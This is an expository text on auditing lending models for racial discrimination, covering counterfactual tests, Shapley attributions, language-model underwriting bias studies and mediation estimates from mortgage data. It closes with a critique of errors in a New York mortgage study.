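Changing one entry can produce a file unlike any that a real applicant would submit. Sen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lender whose younger applicants have low incomes and whose older ones have high incomes. Suppose that every 25-year-old applicant earns 30,000 and every 50-year-old earns 60,000. One program approves anyone earning at least 45,000, and another approves anyone aged at least 40. The two programs make the same decision on every real file, so an auditor cannot tell from past decisions which one the lender uses. But if the auditor submits a file for a 25-year-old earning 60,000, the first program approves it and the second refuses it.

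The test gives the right answer about each program, but the training data did not favor one program over the other. Two lenders with the same data and equally accurate models could therefore get opposite answers about whether age affects their decisions. The difference would affect young applicants with high incomes.

Sen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose some region of possible files contains only 1% of real ones, but the test moves a real file from outside the region into it 40% of the time. Then for any model, even one that ignores the input being changed, there is another model that disagrees with it on at most 1% of real files but whose decisions change in at least 20% of the tests. They also prove that if two models disagree on at most 1% of real files and at most 3% of the artificial ones, their measured influences differ by at most 4 percentage points.

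Their remedy follows from the second result. An auditor picks an input whose influence looks suspicious, an expert decides what the right output would be for some of the artificial files, and the lender adds those files and outputs to the training data and refits the model. In their experiments, this brought the inputs' influences close to the intended ones without reducing accuracy on ordinary files. However, the right outputs came from another trained model instead of an expert. A lender has no such source, since nobody knows whether a 25-year-old with an income of 60 would repay if no such person has ever borrowed.

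### Influence that moves to a proxy

Input-only tests can also mislead an auditor who compares a model before and after the lender removes a protected attribute. Grabowicz and colleagues, whose example of loan officers and postcodes appeared earlier, give the arithmetic. The officers set the interest rate as

rate = b − x1 − z

where b is a base rate, x1 is salary and z is race, coded positive for white applicants and negative for others. Postcode, x2, plays no part in these decisions but has a correlation of r with race. If all the variables have the same spread and salary is unrelated to the other two, a model fitted without race becomes

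rate = b − x1 − r·x2

The fitting procedure gives postcode a weight of r, its correlation with race, because postcode is the best remaining predictor of race. An input-only test of race now returns zero, but r² of the original racial gap remains, because postcode predicts race imperfectly and the groups differ only partly in postcode. If r is 0.6, 36% of the gap remains.

The same thing happens if the invented lender drops group membership and refits its program to its old scores. Suppose that half the applicants belong to each group and that u1, the part of income unrelated to group, has a standard deviation of 10. The refitted program is S = 492 + 2.1I − 2D. The weight on income has risen from 2 to 2.1. Since members of group 1 earn 10 thousand less on average, 1 of the original 5 points remains in the income term. An auditor who looked only at the new program would see an ordinary weight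 on income, but could find the source of the extra 0.1 by comparing it with the old program.

One method that Grabowicz and colleagues propose for preventing this shift is to fit a model that includes race and then average its predictions over the possible values of race. For the loan officers this gives b − x1, with no weight on postcode. The method requires data on race, which American lenders are often not allowed to collect.

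### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miss influences that inputs have jointly. If a program refuses an applicant for either of two reasons, correcting one of them alone changes nothing. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of cooperation, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. For n inputs, the credit given to input i is

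φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

The formula does not specify what values the program should receive for the unknown inputs. One version draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs, which breaks the dependence between inputs. Another draws them from people who share the applicant's known values, which keeps the dependence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

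An example shows how much the choice matters. A program computes an applicant's score S from income I alone, as S = 400 + 2I, though the file also records card spending. The applicant earns 45, the average income is 55, and the average income among people with the same card spending as the applicant is 49.

| | Dependence broken | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 510 | 510 |
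| Only income known | 490 | 490 |
| Only spending known | 510 | 498 |
| Both known | 490 | 490 |
| Credit to income | −20 | −14 |
| Credit to spending | 0 | −6 |

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, each with a weight of one half. When the calculation keeps the dependence between the inputs, revealing spending first lowers the expected score by 12 points and revealing it second changes nothing. Spending therefore gets −6 points, even though the program never reads the spending column. If spending predicted income perfectly, each input would get −10 points.

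Janzing and colleagues recommend breaking the dependence, because an unused input is not a cause of the program's output. They are right for an auditor who wants to know what the program does. Keeping the dependence would attribute some of the invented applicant's low score to group membership even in the blind lender's program, which has no group term. That could alert an auditor to a proxy, but it could equally lead the auditor to accuse the lender of using a column it had deleted. The drawback of breaking the dependence is that the program has to score artificial files, which has the problems described above.

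Heskes and colleagues (2020) proposed a further version, "causal Shapley values", which follows a causal graph. When the analyst fixes the known inputs, the unknown inputs they affect change in response, and the others keep their usual distribution. In the example, spending does not affect income, so spending gets no credit. If the unused column were years of education, and giving people the applicant's education would lead them to earn 49 on average, education would get −6. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, note that this version captures both direct and indirect effects but requires the complete graph.

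The invented lender's graph is known, so its applicant's score of 505 can be divided in each way. With half the applicants in each group, the average score is 529.5, so the gap to explain is the 24.5 points by which this applicant falls below the average.

| Input | Dependence broken | Causal graph, all orderings | Causal graph, causes revealed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | −2.50 | −8.17 | −14.50 |
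| Income | −20.00 | −16.67 | −12.00 |
| Debt ratio | −2.00 | +0.33 | +2.00 |

None of the Shapley values for group equals the input-only effect of 5 points or the total effect of 29 points. Shapley values compare the applicant with an average over all applicants, half of whom are already in group 1, so the first column contains half of the input-only effect and the last contains half of the total effect. The middle column splits the points that pass through income between group and income, and it matches no effect that an auditor would normally ask about. Even the sign for the debt ratio depends on the version, because the applicant's ratio of 40 is worse than the overall average of 39 but better than the 41 expected of someone who earns 45.

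The last column uses only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that this gives a cause no share of the gains that arise only in combination with its effects. A linear score has no such gains, but a cutoff can create them. Sun and colleagues would credit individual arrows in the graph instead of inputs. They also fault the version that breaks dependence for missing a feature's influence through other features, which is a defect only if the question is about the applicant's life and not about the program.

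Analysts seldom have the causal graph, so Ng and colleagues learn it from data. Their method, Causal SHAP, uses one algorithm to find the arrows and another to estimate the strength of each. It calculates Shapley values using the graph, multiplies each by the input's share of the total causal effect on the outcome being predicted, and rescales the results so that they again add up to the gap.

The multiplication makes the method unsuitable for auditing a credit model. Ng and colleagues prove that an input with no causal path to the predicted outcome, which here is default, gets an attribution of zero. The programming error described earlier takes fifty points off everyone whose surname begins with Z. Surnames do not cause default, so Causal SHAP would give the surname zero even for an applicant who lost the loan because of that error. An auditor could fix this by making the program's score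 the outcome, but would still depend on a graph learned from data, with the weaknesses already described.

### Rankings that change when the lender retrains

Many reports use Shapley values only to rank the inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model relies on it more. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs without ties.

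To prove this, suppose that one training run produces a model that relies more on income than on the debt ratio, and another produces a model that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of these attributes first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first for the second model, which is a contradiction.

This result depends on the assumption that two such runs exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when the two inputs are interchangeable in the data, training involves some randomness, and the procedure doesn't favor either one by design. In that case, a complete ranking reverses the order of the two inputs between two training runs half the time. They suggest that a lender could see this with income and debt ratio, whose correlation they put at 0.7 to 0.85. But these inputs are not interchangeable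 in real data. If income carries clearly more information about default, every run may rank it above debt ratio, and a ranking of this pair can then have all three properties. Correlation therefore makes reversals likely but doesn't guarantee them. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

How unequally a model treats two similar inputs depends on the type of model. Lasso, a form of regression that drops redundant inputs, keeps one and gives the other no weight. Random forests treat them almost equally because each tree is grown separately. For gradient boosting, a formula in the paper predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured input will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

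Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. The lender trains at least 25 models, averages their Shapley values and reports a tie where the order is unclear, which in their tests cut reversals to below 1%. This is sensible for describing what drives credit scores in general, but less suitable for explaining one refusal, because only one of those models made the decision. An auditor can still rank that model's inputs faithfully and without ties, but under the theorem the order may change when the lender retrains the model.

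### Loan applications judged by language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read an application as text. This suits them to input-only tests, because a researcher can write the same application twice and change only the applicant's stated race, or a name that suggests it, as economists have done with CVs. Lenders do not usually let these models make loan decisions on their own, but may use them to extract information from documents or deal with customers.

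*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to lending. The fuller version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. The researchers made six versions of each application, pairing each of three credit scores with an applicant labelled either Black or white, for a total of 6,000. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

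GPT-4 Turbo approved applications labelled Black 8.5 percentage points less often than the same applications labelled white. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. GPT-4 Turbo also recommended interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher for the applications labelled Black. Both gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores, at 13.3 percentage points for approvals and 47 basis points for interest rates.

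The researchers repeated the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were available in April 2024. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gap was less consistent, partly because Meta's two models approved almost every application. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus returned usable answers for only 74% of the applications labelled Black, compared with nearly all of those labelled white. Its approval gap of 9.8 percentage points therefore excludes the other 26%, and it is unknown how the model would have decided them.

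The gaps were smaller when the signal of race was weaker. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with names that most people associate with one race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points and the rate gap to 10 basis points. When they used the name of a city with many or few Black residents, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

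In the same study, adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. It also lowered the rates recommended for white applicants by about 11 basis points, so it changed more than the model's response to race. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. These results come from a single model that is now almost three years old, and neither instruction explicitly told it to ignore race.

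*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a January 2026 conference, adds a test on 1,000 real loans with the borrowers' actual race. When the file disclosed race, the model recommended rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for others with similar credit scores, debts and down payments. When it did not, the difference was about 5 basis points and not statistically significant. Black borrowers did not fall behind on payments significantly more often, but the margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way, so the sample was too small to show that the risks were equal.

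Cook and Kazinnik obtained similar results with five openly available models from July 2024 and 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the file gave a full financial profile and race, all five models set higher average rates for Black applicants, by 5 to 32 basis points. When it gave only a credit score and race, the results were erratic, and one model set rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants. The researchers then replaced race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where almost all students belong to the Mormon church. The gaps were 1 to 16 basis points, though this comparison changes the applicant's likely religion as well as race. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions of the kind Bowen and colleagues used hide a bias without removing it. They cut the gaps by a third on average by altering the models' internal calculations.

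Experiments from 2026 have found much smaller differences. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.27% of those with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one. Those counts imply a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to rule out a gap like the 1.3 points GPT-4 Turbo showed for names. Models from Alibaba and Meta also treated the two groups alike. However, they also found that the models still represented race internally and that interventions could make it affect decisions, so a finding of equal treatment applies only to the model and instructions tested.

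The newest models have done about as well. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only names signalled race and sex. For lending, each model was given 12 credit files under 40 names. Across all three fields, none of the 36 differences that the researchers had planned to test was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In lending, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, a tiny difference that was not significant after the correction. When the models ranked loan applicants against each other, the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

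Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in their own work that other auditors could easily repeat. In one part of the hiring test, the schedule for assigning names put Black names on weaker applications, which made those names seem to lower ratings by 0.32 points. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications. Switching names isolates the effect of the name only if every name appears equally often on every application.

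The evidence does not yet show that language models have stopped responding to race in lending. The two experiments from 2026 signalled race through names, which had small effects even in 2024, and neither tested interest rates, where the earlier gaps were most consistent. They do not show whether a current model would set a higher rate if the file stated that the applicant was Black. Hiring studies also suggest that results vary between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on matched CVs and found that racial bias had reversed direction between older and newer generations.

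The measured bias can also depend on which signal of group membership is used. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias varied. An auditor should therefore try several signals and report each result separately.

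Names can also affect an application before anyone decides on it. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven language models on mortgage files, adding a bank transfer to an applicant's statement and varying the sender's name. The models classed transfers from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases, and the rate for non-English names was 58.3 percentage points higher on average. A lender might query a foreign deposit or exclude it from the applicant's funds. If a conventional program then scored the file, switching the name at that stage would show no effect, because the name would already have changed the other inputs. To detect the effect, the auditor has to change the name on the original documents and rerun the whole process.

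## Estimating direct and indirect effects from loan data

Switching the group entry in an applicant's file shows how a program responds to that entry, but not what the applicant would have earned in the other group. To estimate the indirect effect, an auditor therefore needs data on many applicants. An auditor who has the program only has to assume that group membership and the applicants' finances have no hidden common causes. An auditor who has only a record of past decisions must also assume that the finances and the decisions have no hidden common causes.

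### When the auditor can run the program

Let M stand for all the entries that group membership may affect, which for the invented lender are income and debt ratio. Let W stand for recorded characteristics that came earlier, such as age. The program is a known function s(a, m, w). Direct and indirect effects on its output are differences between averages of the form

E[s(a, M(a′), W)]

This is the average score when the group entry is a but applicants have the incomes and debts they would have as members of group a′. Suppose that among applicants who are alike on W, nothing hidden affects both group membership and M. Then, for applicants with W = w,

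E[s(a, M(a′), w) | W=w]

= E[s(a, M(a′), w) | A=a′, W=w]

= E[s(a, M, w) | A=a′, W=w]

The second line follows from the assumption, which lets members of group a′ stand in for everyone with the same W. The third follows from consistency, because members of group a′ already have the incomes and debts that go with that group. The auditor needs only the program and real files from group a′ to calculate the third line.

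This derivation can hold even when hidden causes affect both income and the score. Parents' wealth, for example, may affect income and debts, but it can change the score only by changing entries in the file, which the auditor has. An earlier example showed that hidden wealth can distort the estimated effect of a pay rise on debt. Hidden wealth causes no such problem here if it is unrelated to group among people with the same W, because the auditor takes each applicant's income and debt ratio together.

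The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect every entry that the program reads, along with the earlier characteristics W.
2. Run each applicant's file twice, once with the group entry at 0 and once at 1.
3. Within each level of W, average the scores separately for each group's files and each setting of the entry.
4. Average the results over W, using the mix of all applicants and not the mix in either group.
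5. For the direct effect, take group 1's files and subtract the average with the entry at 1 from the average with it at 0. For the indirect effect, keep the entry at 1 and subtract the average for group 1's files from the average for group 0's.

Suppose that the invented lender's groups are equally large but differ in age. Three quarters of group 1 are under 40, and three quarters of group 0 are 40 or over. In group 0, younger applicants earn 55 on average and older ones 65, and in group 1 both figures are 10 lower. The runs give these average scores:

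| Files and group entry | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0's files, entry 0 | 532 | 556 |
| Group 0's files, entry 1 | 527 | 551 |
| Group 1's files, entry 0 | 508 | 532 |
| Group 1's files, entry 1 | 503 | 527 |

Group 0 averages 550 and group 1 averages 509, a raw gap of 41 points. Within each age band, the direct effect is 5 points and the indirect effect is 24. The other 12 points come from the difference in age. An auditor interested in decisions can follow the same steps with approvals instead of scores.

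When W contains many characteristics, few applicants share the same values, so the auditor instead weights each file by 1/P(A=a | W), where a is the applicant's own group. A quarter of the applicants aged 40 or over belong to group 1, so each group 1 applicant in that age range counts four times. Chikahara and colleagues use such weighted averages to train a fair classifier. They treat the classifier as the equation for the output, so they don't have to estimate that equation from data.

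The auditor needs members of both groups at each level of W. Both groups need not appear at each income, because the program can score any combination of entries. Dividing the indirect effect between income and debt requires the stronger assumptions described earlier.

### When only past decisions are available

An auditor of human loan officers can't run them again on an altered file. Researchers who use public mortgage data have the same problem, since the data show applicants' finances and the lenders' answers but not how the lenders reached them. Let Y be 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, and from here on let a positive effect mean extra denials from belonging to group 1. The researcher has to estimate

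μ(a, m, w) = E[Y | A=a, M=m, W=w]

which is the denial rate among applicants with group a, finances m and earlier characteristics w. The counterfactual denial rate is then

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ μ(a, m, w) P(m | a′, w) P(w)

with the sum running over all values of m and w.

This formula treats μ as the denial rate that people would have if somebody gave them the finances m. That is correct only if applicants in the same group with the same W but different finances don't also differ in some hidden way that affects the decision. Unrecorded savings would violate this condition if they keep people out of debt and also make the lender more likely to approve them. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (Farbmacher, Huber and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption separately from the assumption that the attribute has no hidden causes.

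Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, stress that the assumption is strong. Even assigning the attribute at random would not guarantee it, because people's finances would still differ for reasons that nobody recorded. They also cite a proof that recording the confounder is not always enough. If group membership affects the confounder, as it might if the confounder is self-employment, researchers generally can't identify natural effects through finances alone from the data. They can often avoid this problem by treating self-employment as another mediator, but they then measure a broader indirect effect.

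### Regression, weighting and their combination

Suppose that the only mediator is whether the applicant has high debts, that no earlier characteristics matter, and that the assumptions hold.

| | Share with high debts | Denied with low debts | Denied with high debts | Denied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Group 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 22% |

The missing number is the denial rate that group 1 would have with group 0's debts. Outcome regression averages group 1's denial rates over group 0's debts, which gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The direct effect is 14 − 9 = 5 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 22 − 14 = 8 percentage points.

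Weighting produces the same 14% from group 1's actual decisions. A member of group 1 with low debts counts 0.8/0.4 = 2 times and a member with high debts counts 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 of a time, so the reweighted group has the same debts as group 0. In general the weight is

f(M | 0, W) / [P(A=1 | W) f(M | 1, W)]

where f(M | a, W) is the probability, or density, of finances M in group a. If few members of group 1 have finances typical of group 0, those few get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

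The two methods agree here because the table contains exact rates for every combination. With several continuous mediators, researchers have to fit models, and then the answers can differ. Regression depends on good models of the decisions and the mediators, while weighting depends on good models of the mediators and of group membership. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser combine them. For each applicant they calculate

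η + [A=0]/P(A=0 | W) × {μ(1, M, W) − η} + [A=1] × weight × {Y − μ(1, M, W)}

and then average over all applicants. Here [A=0] is 1 for members of group 0 and 0 for everybody else, and [A=1] is the reverse. The term η is the regression estimate of group 1's denial rate with group 0's finances, given W. The middle term uses group 0's actual finances to correct errors in the mediator model, and the last uses group 1's actual decisions to correct errors in the decision model.

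If the decision model in the example put every denial rate for group 1 two points too low, regression alone would give 12% instead of 14%. Actual denial rates would then exceed the predicted rates by two points on average, and the last term would add those two points back. The combined estimate is right in large samples if any two of the three models are right, and the researcher needn't know which two. In a simulation with 600 observations, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser left an interaction out of the outcome model. The regression estimate of the direct effect was wrong by 0.5 on average, and the combined estimate by 0.004.

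Researchers now often fit the three models with machine learning. A flexible model partly memorises the decisions it was trained on, so its errors on those applicants are misleadingly small, which makes the correction terms too small as well. Cross-fitting avoids this. The researcher divides the applicants into, say, five parts, fits the models on four, calculates the expression above for the fifth, and repeats this for each of the other parts.

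Farbmacher and colleagues show why the combination suits slow-learning models. Its remaining error depends on products of the models' errors, so two models that are each off by a tenth produce an error of about a hundredth. They also replace the ratio of densities, which is hard to estimate for several mediators at once, with

f(M | 0, W)/f(M | 1, W) = [P(A=0 | M, W)/P(A=1 | M, W)] × [P(A=1 | W)/P(A=0 | W)]

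The researcher then needs only two ordinary classifiers that predict group membership, one with the mediators and one without. In simulations with 200 candidate control variables, raising the sample from 1,000 to 4,000 roughly halved the spread of the estimates, as it would for a simple average. Discarding observations with estimated probabilities below 5% limited extreme weights but also changed the population that the estimate describes.

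All of this corrects errors in fitted models, and none of it removes bias from a hidden cause of both finances and decisions.

### The New York mortgage study

Duraimurugan Rajamanickam's working paper *Decomposing Discrimination* (March 2026) applied these methods to the 89,465 New York mortgage applications from 2022 described earlier. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. The paper reports a total effect of 7.9 points, of which 1.9 are direct (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6) and 6.1 indirect (4.1 to 8.0). It divides the indirect effect into 2.4 points through debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 through credit score, 1.4 through income and 0.7 through loan-to-value ratio.

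The decomposition used a random subsample of 30,000 applications, which may explain why its total differs from the raw gap. The calculation took less than a minute on a laptop, so using the full data would have been practical and would probably have narrowed the intervals by about 40%. The division among mediators is weak because it multiplies regression coefficients for each mediator separately, even though income is part of the debt-to-income ratio.

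The error in Rajamanickam's proof, noted earlier, is a more serious problem. The proof sets E[Y(a, m) | A=a] equal to E[Y | A=a, M=m], which in general requires that no unobserved variable affects both finances and decisions.

An example with a hidden variable U shows how this fails. Let U be 1 for applicants with no savings and 0 for the rest, with half of each group in each category. The lender sees the savings and ignores both group and debts. It denies 10% of applicants with savings and 50% of those without, so P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.4U. Debts depend on both group and savings: the probability of high debts (M=1) is 0.2 for group 0 with savings, 0.6 for group 0 without, 0.6 for group 1 with savings and 0.8 for group 1 without. A researcher who doesn't observe savings would see these figures:

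| | Share of the group | Share without savings | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, low debts | 60% | 33.33% | 23.33% |
| Group 0, high debts | 40% | 75.00% | 40.00% |
| Group 1, low debts | 30% | 33.33% | 23.33% |
| Group 1, high debts | 70% | 57.14% | 32.86% |

The true direct and indirect effects are both zero, since neither group nor debts affect the decision. The example also satisfies all three of the paper's assumptions: nothing hidden links group to debts or to the decision, and both groups are present. Yet the paper's formula gives a direct effect of

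0.6 × (23.33 − 23.33) + 0.4 × (32.86 − 40.00) = −2.9 points

and an indirect effect of

(0.7 − 0.4) × (32.86 − 23.33) = +2.9 points

The error arises because debts are a collider, a common effect of group and savings. Members of group 1 often have high debts even when they have savings, so among people with high debts, they are less likely to lack savings than members of group 0. The lender therefore seems to favour them at the same level of debt. The step in the proof fails for the same reason. If everyone in group 0 had high debts, the lender would deny 30% of them, but it denies 40% of those who actually have high debts. In the New York data the bias could go in either direction, and 2.9 points is more than the reported direct effect.

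The paper also calls its estimate of 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on the natural direct effect, provided that worse finances never help an applicant. This claim, mentioned earlier as a reason to prefer interventional effects, is wrong too. Suppose that half of the people lack savings and that, as members of group 0, they would have high debts and everybody else would have low debts. The lender denies members of group 1 whenever their debts are high, but denies members of group 0 only if they also lack savings. If each person had the debts they would have in group 0, the lender would make the same decision whichever group they belonged to, so the natural direct effect is zero. The interventional effect shuffles these debts among people, which gives high debts to some who have savings. The lender would then deny half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0, so the interventional direct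 effect is 25 points, which is larger than the natural effect.

The printed estimator has further errors. To estimate the direct effect, a researcher should subtract group 0's denial rate from the combined estimate described above. The researcher computes the estimate by averaging an expression called the influence function over applicants. Compared with Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser's result, the paper's influence function has the wrong sign on both corrections for errors in the decision model. It also reweights group 0's decisions, which need no adjustment for finances, and omits the term that corrects the mediator model.

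With the wrong signs, the corrections add to errors instead of removing them. In the earlier example, a decision model that was 2 points too low for group 1 would reduce the estimated direct effect from 5 points to 3. The standard correction would restore it to 5, but the printed one would lower it to 1. The printed formula is therefore not doubly robust, although the paper claims it is. The software may use the right formula, but anyone who programs the method from the paper will reproduce the mistake.

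### A credit score inferred from the decision

Rajamanickam inferred applicants' credit scores from lenders' interest rates and reasons for denial, so the inferred scores depend partly on the loan decisions they are supposed to help cause.

Suppose that Black and white applicants have identical credit, but a lender denies 20% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones and always cites credit as the reason. Suppose also that every denied applicant gets a low inferred score, as do 10% of the approved borrowers in each group. Then 28% of Black applicants and 19% of white ones will have low inferred scores. The true direct effect is 10 percentage points, but the formula gives a direct effect of 3.6 points and an indirect effect of 6.4. If the lender cites credit in only half of its denials, and the other denied applicants get higher inferred scores, the direct effect becomes 8.3 points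 and the indirect effect 1.7. In both cases, some of the discrimination appears in the data as a difference in creditworthiness.

Interest rates could have a similar effect. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others of equal risk on loans with government-backed guarantees. An analyst who infers credit scores from interest rates would therefore assign these borrowers lower scores than others of equal risk. The paper that uses inferred scores predicts that they will bias its estimate of the indirect effect towards zero, as random measurement error often would, but these examples show that they could inflate it instead.

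*Decomposing Discrimination* also compares its estimate of race's direct effect, 1.9 points, with Shapley values, which attributed only 0.8 points to race in a model trained to predict denials. The paper says the results differ because the mediators absorb the indirect effect. That would explain why the Shapley value for race excludes the 6.1-point indirect effect, but not why it is smaller than the direct effect. However, 0.8 is well inside the confidence interval for the direct effect, so the two results don't clearly disagree.

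The loan data are sound evidence that Black applicants in New York had worse outcomes and less favourable finances. However, the split of the raw gap in outcomes into 23% direct and 77% indirect effects is not reliable enough to show how much of the gap came from lenders' treatment of race.

### Studies with lenders' own credit scores

Researchers with access to confidential data don't have to infer credit scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly 9 million American applications from 2018 and 2019. Their data include each applicant's credit score and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, a program that lenders consult before deciding. Government-backed mortgage bodies run these programs, which are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood.

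Lenders denied Black applicants 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. The gap was 4.3 points among applicants with the same automated recommendation, and 2 points among those who also applied to the same lender and had similar credit scores, debts, down payments, incomes and loan amounts. With the same controls, the gap with white applicants was 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points for Asian applicants. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s, which used similarly detailed data, found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

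Bhutta and colleagues then used the automated recommendations to check for missing variables. The programs don't use race, so its true direct effect on their recommendations is zero. Yet the programs recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than for white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. A researcher who treated this gap as a direct effect would have wrongly concluded that the programs discriminate directly by race. The programs also consider cash reserves and other facts missing from the mortgage data, and Black applicants evidently did worse on some of them. The corresponding gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were close to zero, so missing inputs to the programs don't explain the gaps in lenders' denials for those groups.

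Lenders often set stricter standards than the programs do. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants and compared this with its unexplained denials of minority applicants. The correlation was 0.63 for Black, 0.50 for Hispanic and 0.65 for Asian applicants, and the most lenient lenders had almost no unexplained gap. Stricter lenders' loans also had fewer late payments, even among borrowers with similar recorded risk. The researchers conclude that unrecorded risk explains part of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points, so the gap overstates disparate treatment. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) keep that conclusion in the *Journal of Finance* version.

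This is good evidence that missing variables matter, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole gap. A strict lender that asks for more documents and exercises more judgement also has more opportunities to treat people differently. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or unverified information, and Bhutta and colleagues found signs in survey data that minority borrowers received poorer service. But the gap was no smaller at online lenders, where automation leaves less room for personal prejudice.

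Other estimates depend heavily on what the data include. *The role of race in mortgage application denials*, which also used the more detailed mortgage data, found denial gaps of 2.9 percentage points for Black applicants, 1.5 for Latino applicants and 2.2 for Asian applicants, in a sample where lenders denied only 3.8% of applications overall. Bhutta and colleagues report that Bartlett and colleagues, who did not have credit scores, estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points. The New York study's estimate of 1.9 points is close to the results from the more detailed data, but this may be a coincidence, given how that study obtained its credit scores.

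Bartlett and colleagues estimate that higher interest rates cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year. They studied guaranteed loans because the guarantor bears most of the risk of default, which gives the lender less reason to charge riskier borrowers more. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences in interest rates of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Borrowers can also pay a larger upfront fee for a lower rate, so an analyst has to compare rates and fees together.

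### Matching effects to legal doctrines

*Decomposing Discrimination* equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact. If this were right, the split would matter a great deal in mortgage cases, where both kinds of claim remain possible. This is because a lender can defend against a disparate impact claim by showing a business need, but has no such defence against a disparate treatment claim.

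For a program, the direct effect closely matches open disparate treatment. For human lenders, Bhutta and colleagues define disparate treatment as whether a lender would deny Black applicants more often than otherwise identical people who presented themselves as white. This comparison holds fixed everything the lender knows, including facts that no dataset records.

An estimate from loan data holds fixed only the recorded facts, so the estimated direct effect is whatever gap between groups those facts don't explain. Suppose a lender requires the same cash reserves of every applicant. The resulting gap appears as an indirect effect if the data include reserves, and as a direct effect if they don't.

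Pooling lenders can also produce an estimated direct effect when every lender treats Black and white applicants alike. Suppose one lender denies 15% of its applicants and another denies 5%, whatever their race. If 70% of Black applicants but only 30% of white applicants go to the stricter lender, the combined denial rates will be 12% and 8%. Unless the two lenders' applicants differ in their recorded finances, the formula will give a direct effect of about 4 percentage points. The New York study pools all the state's lenders, while Bhutta and colleagues compare people who applied to the same lender.

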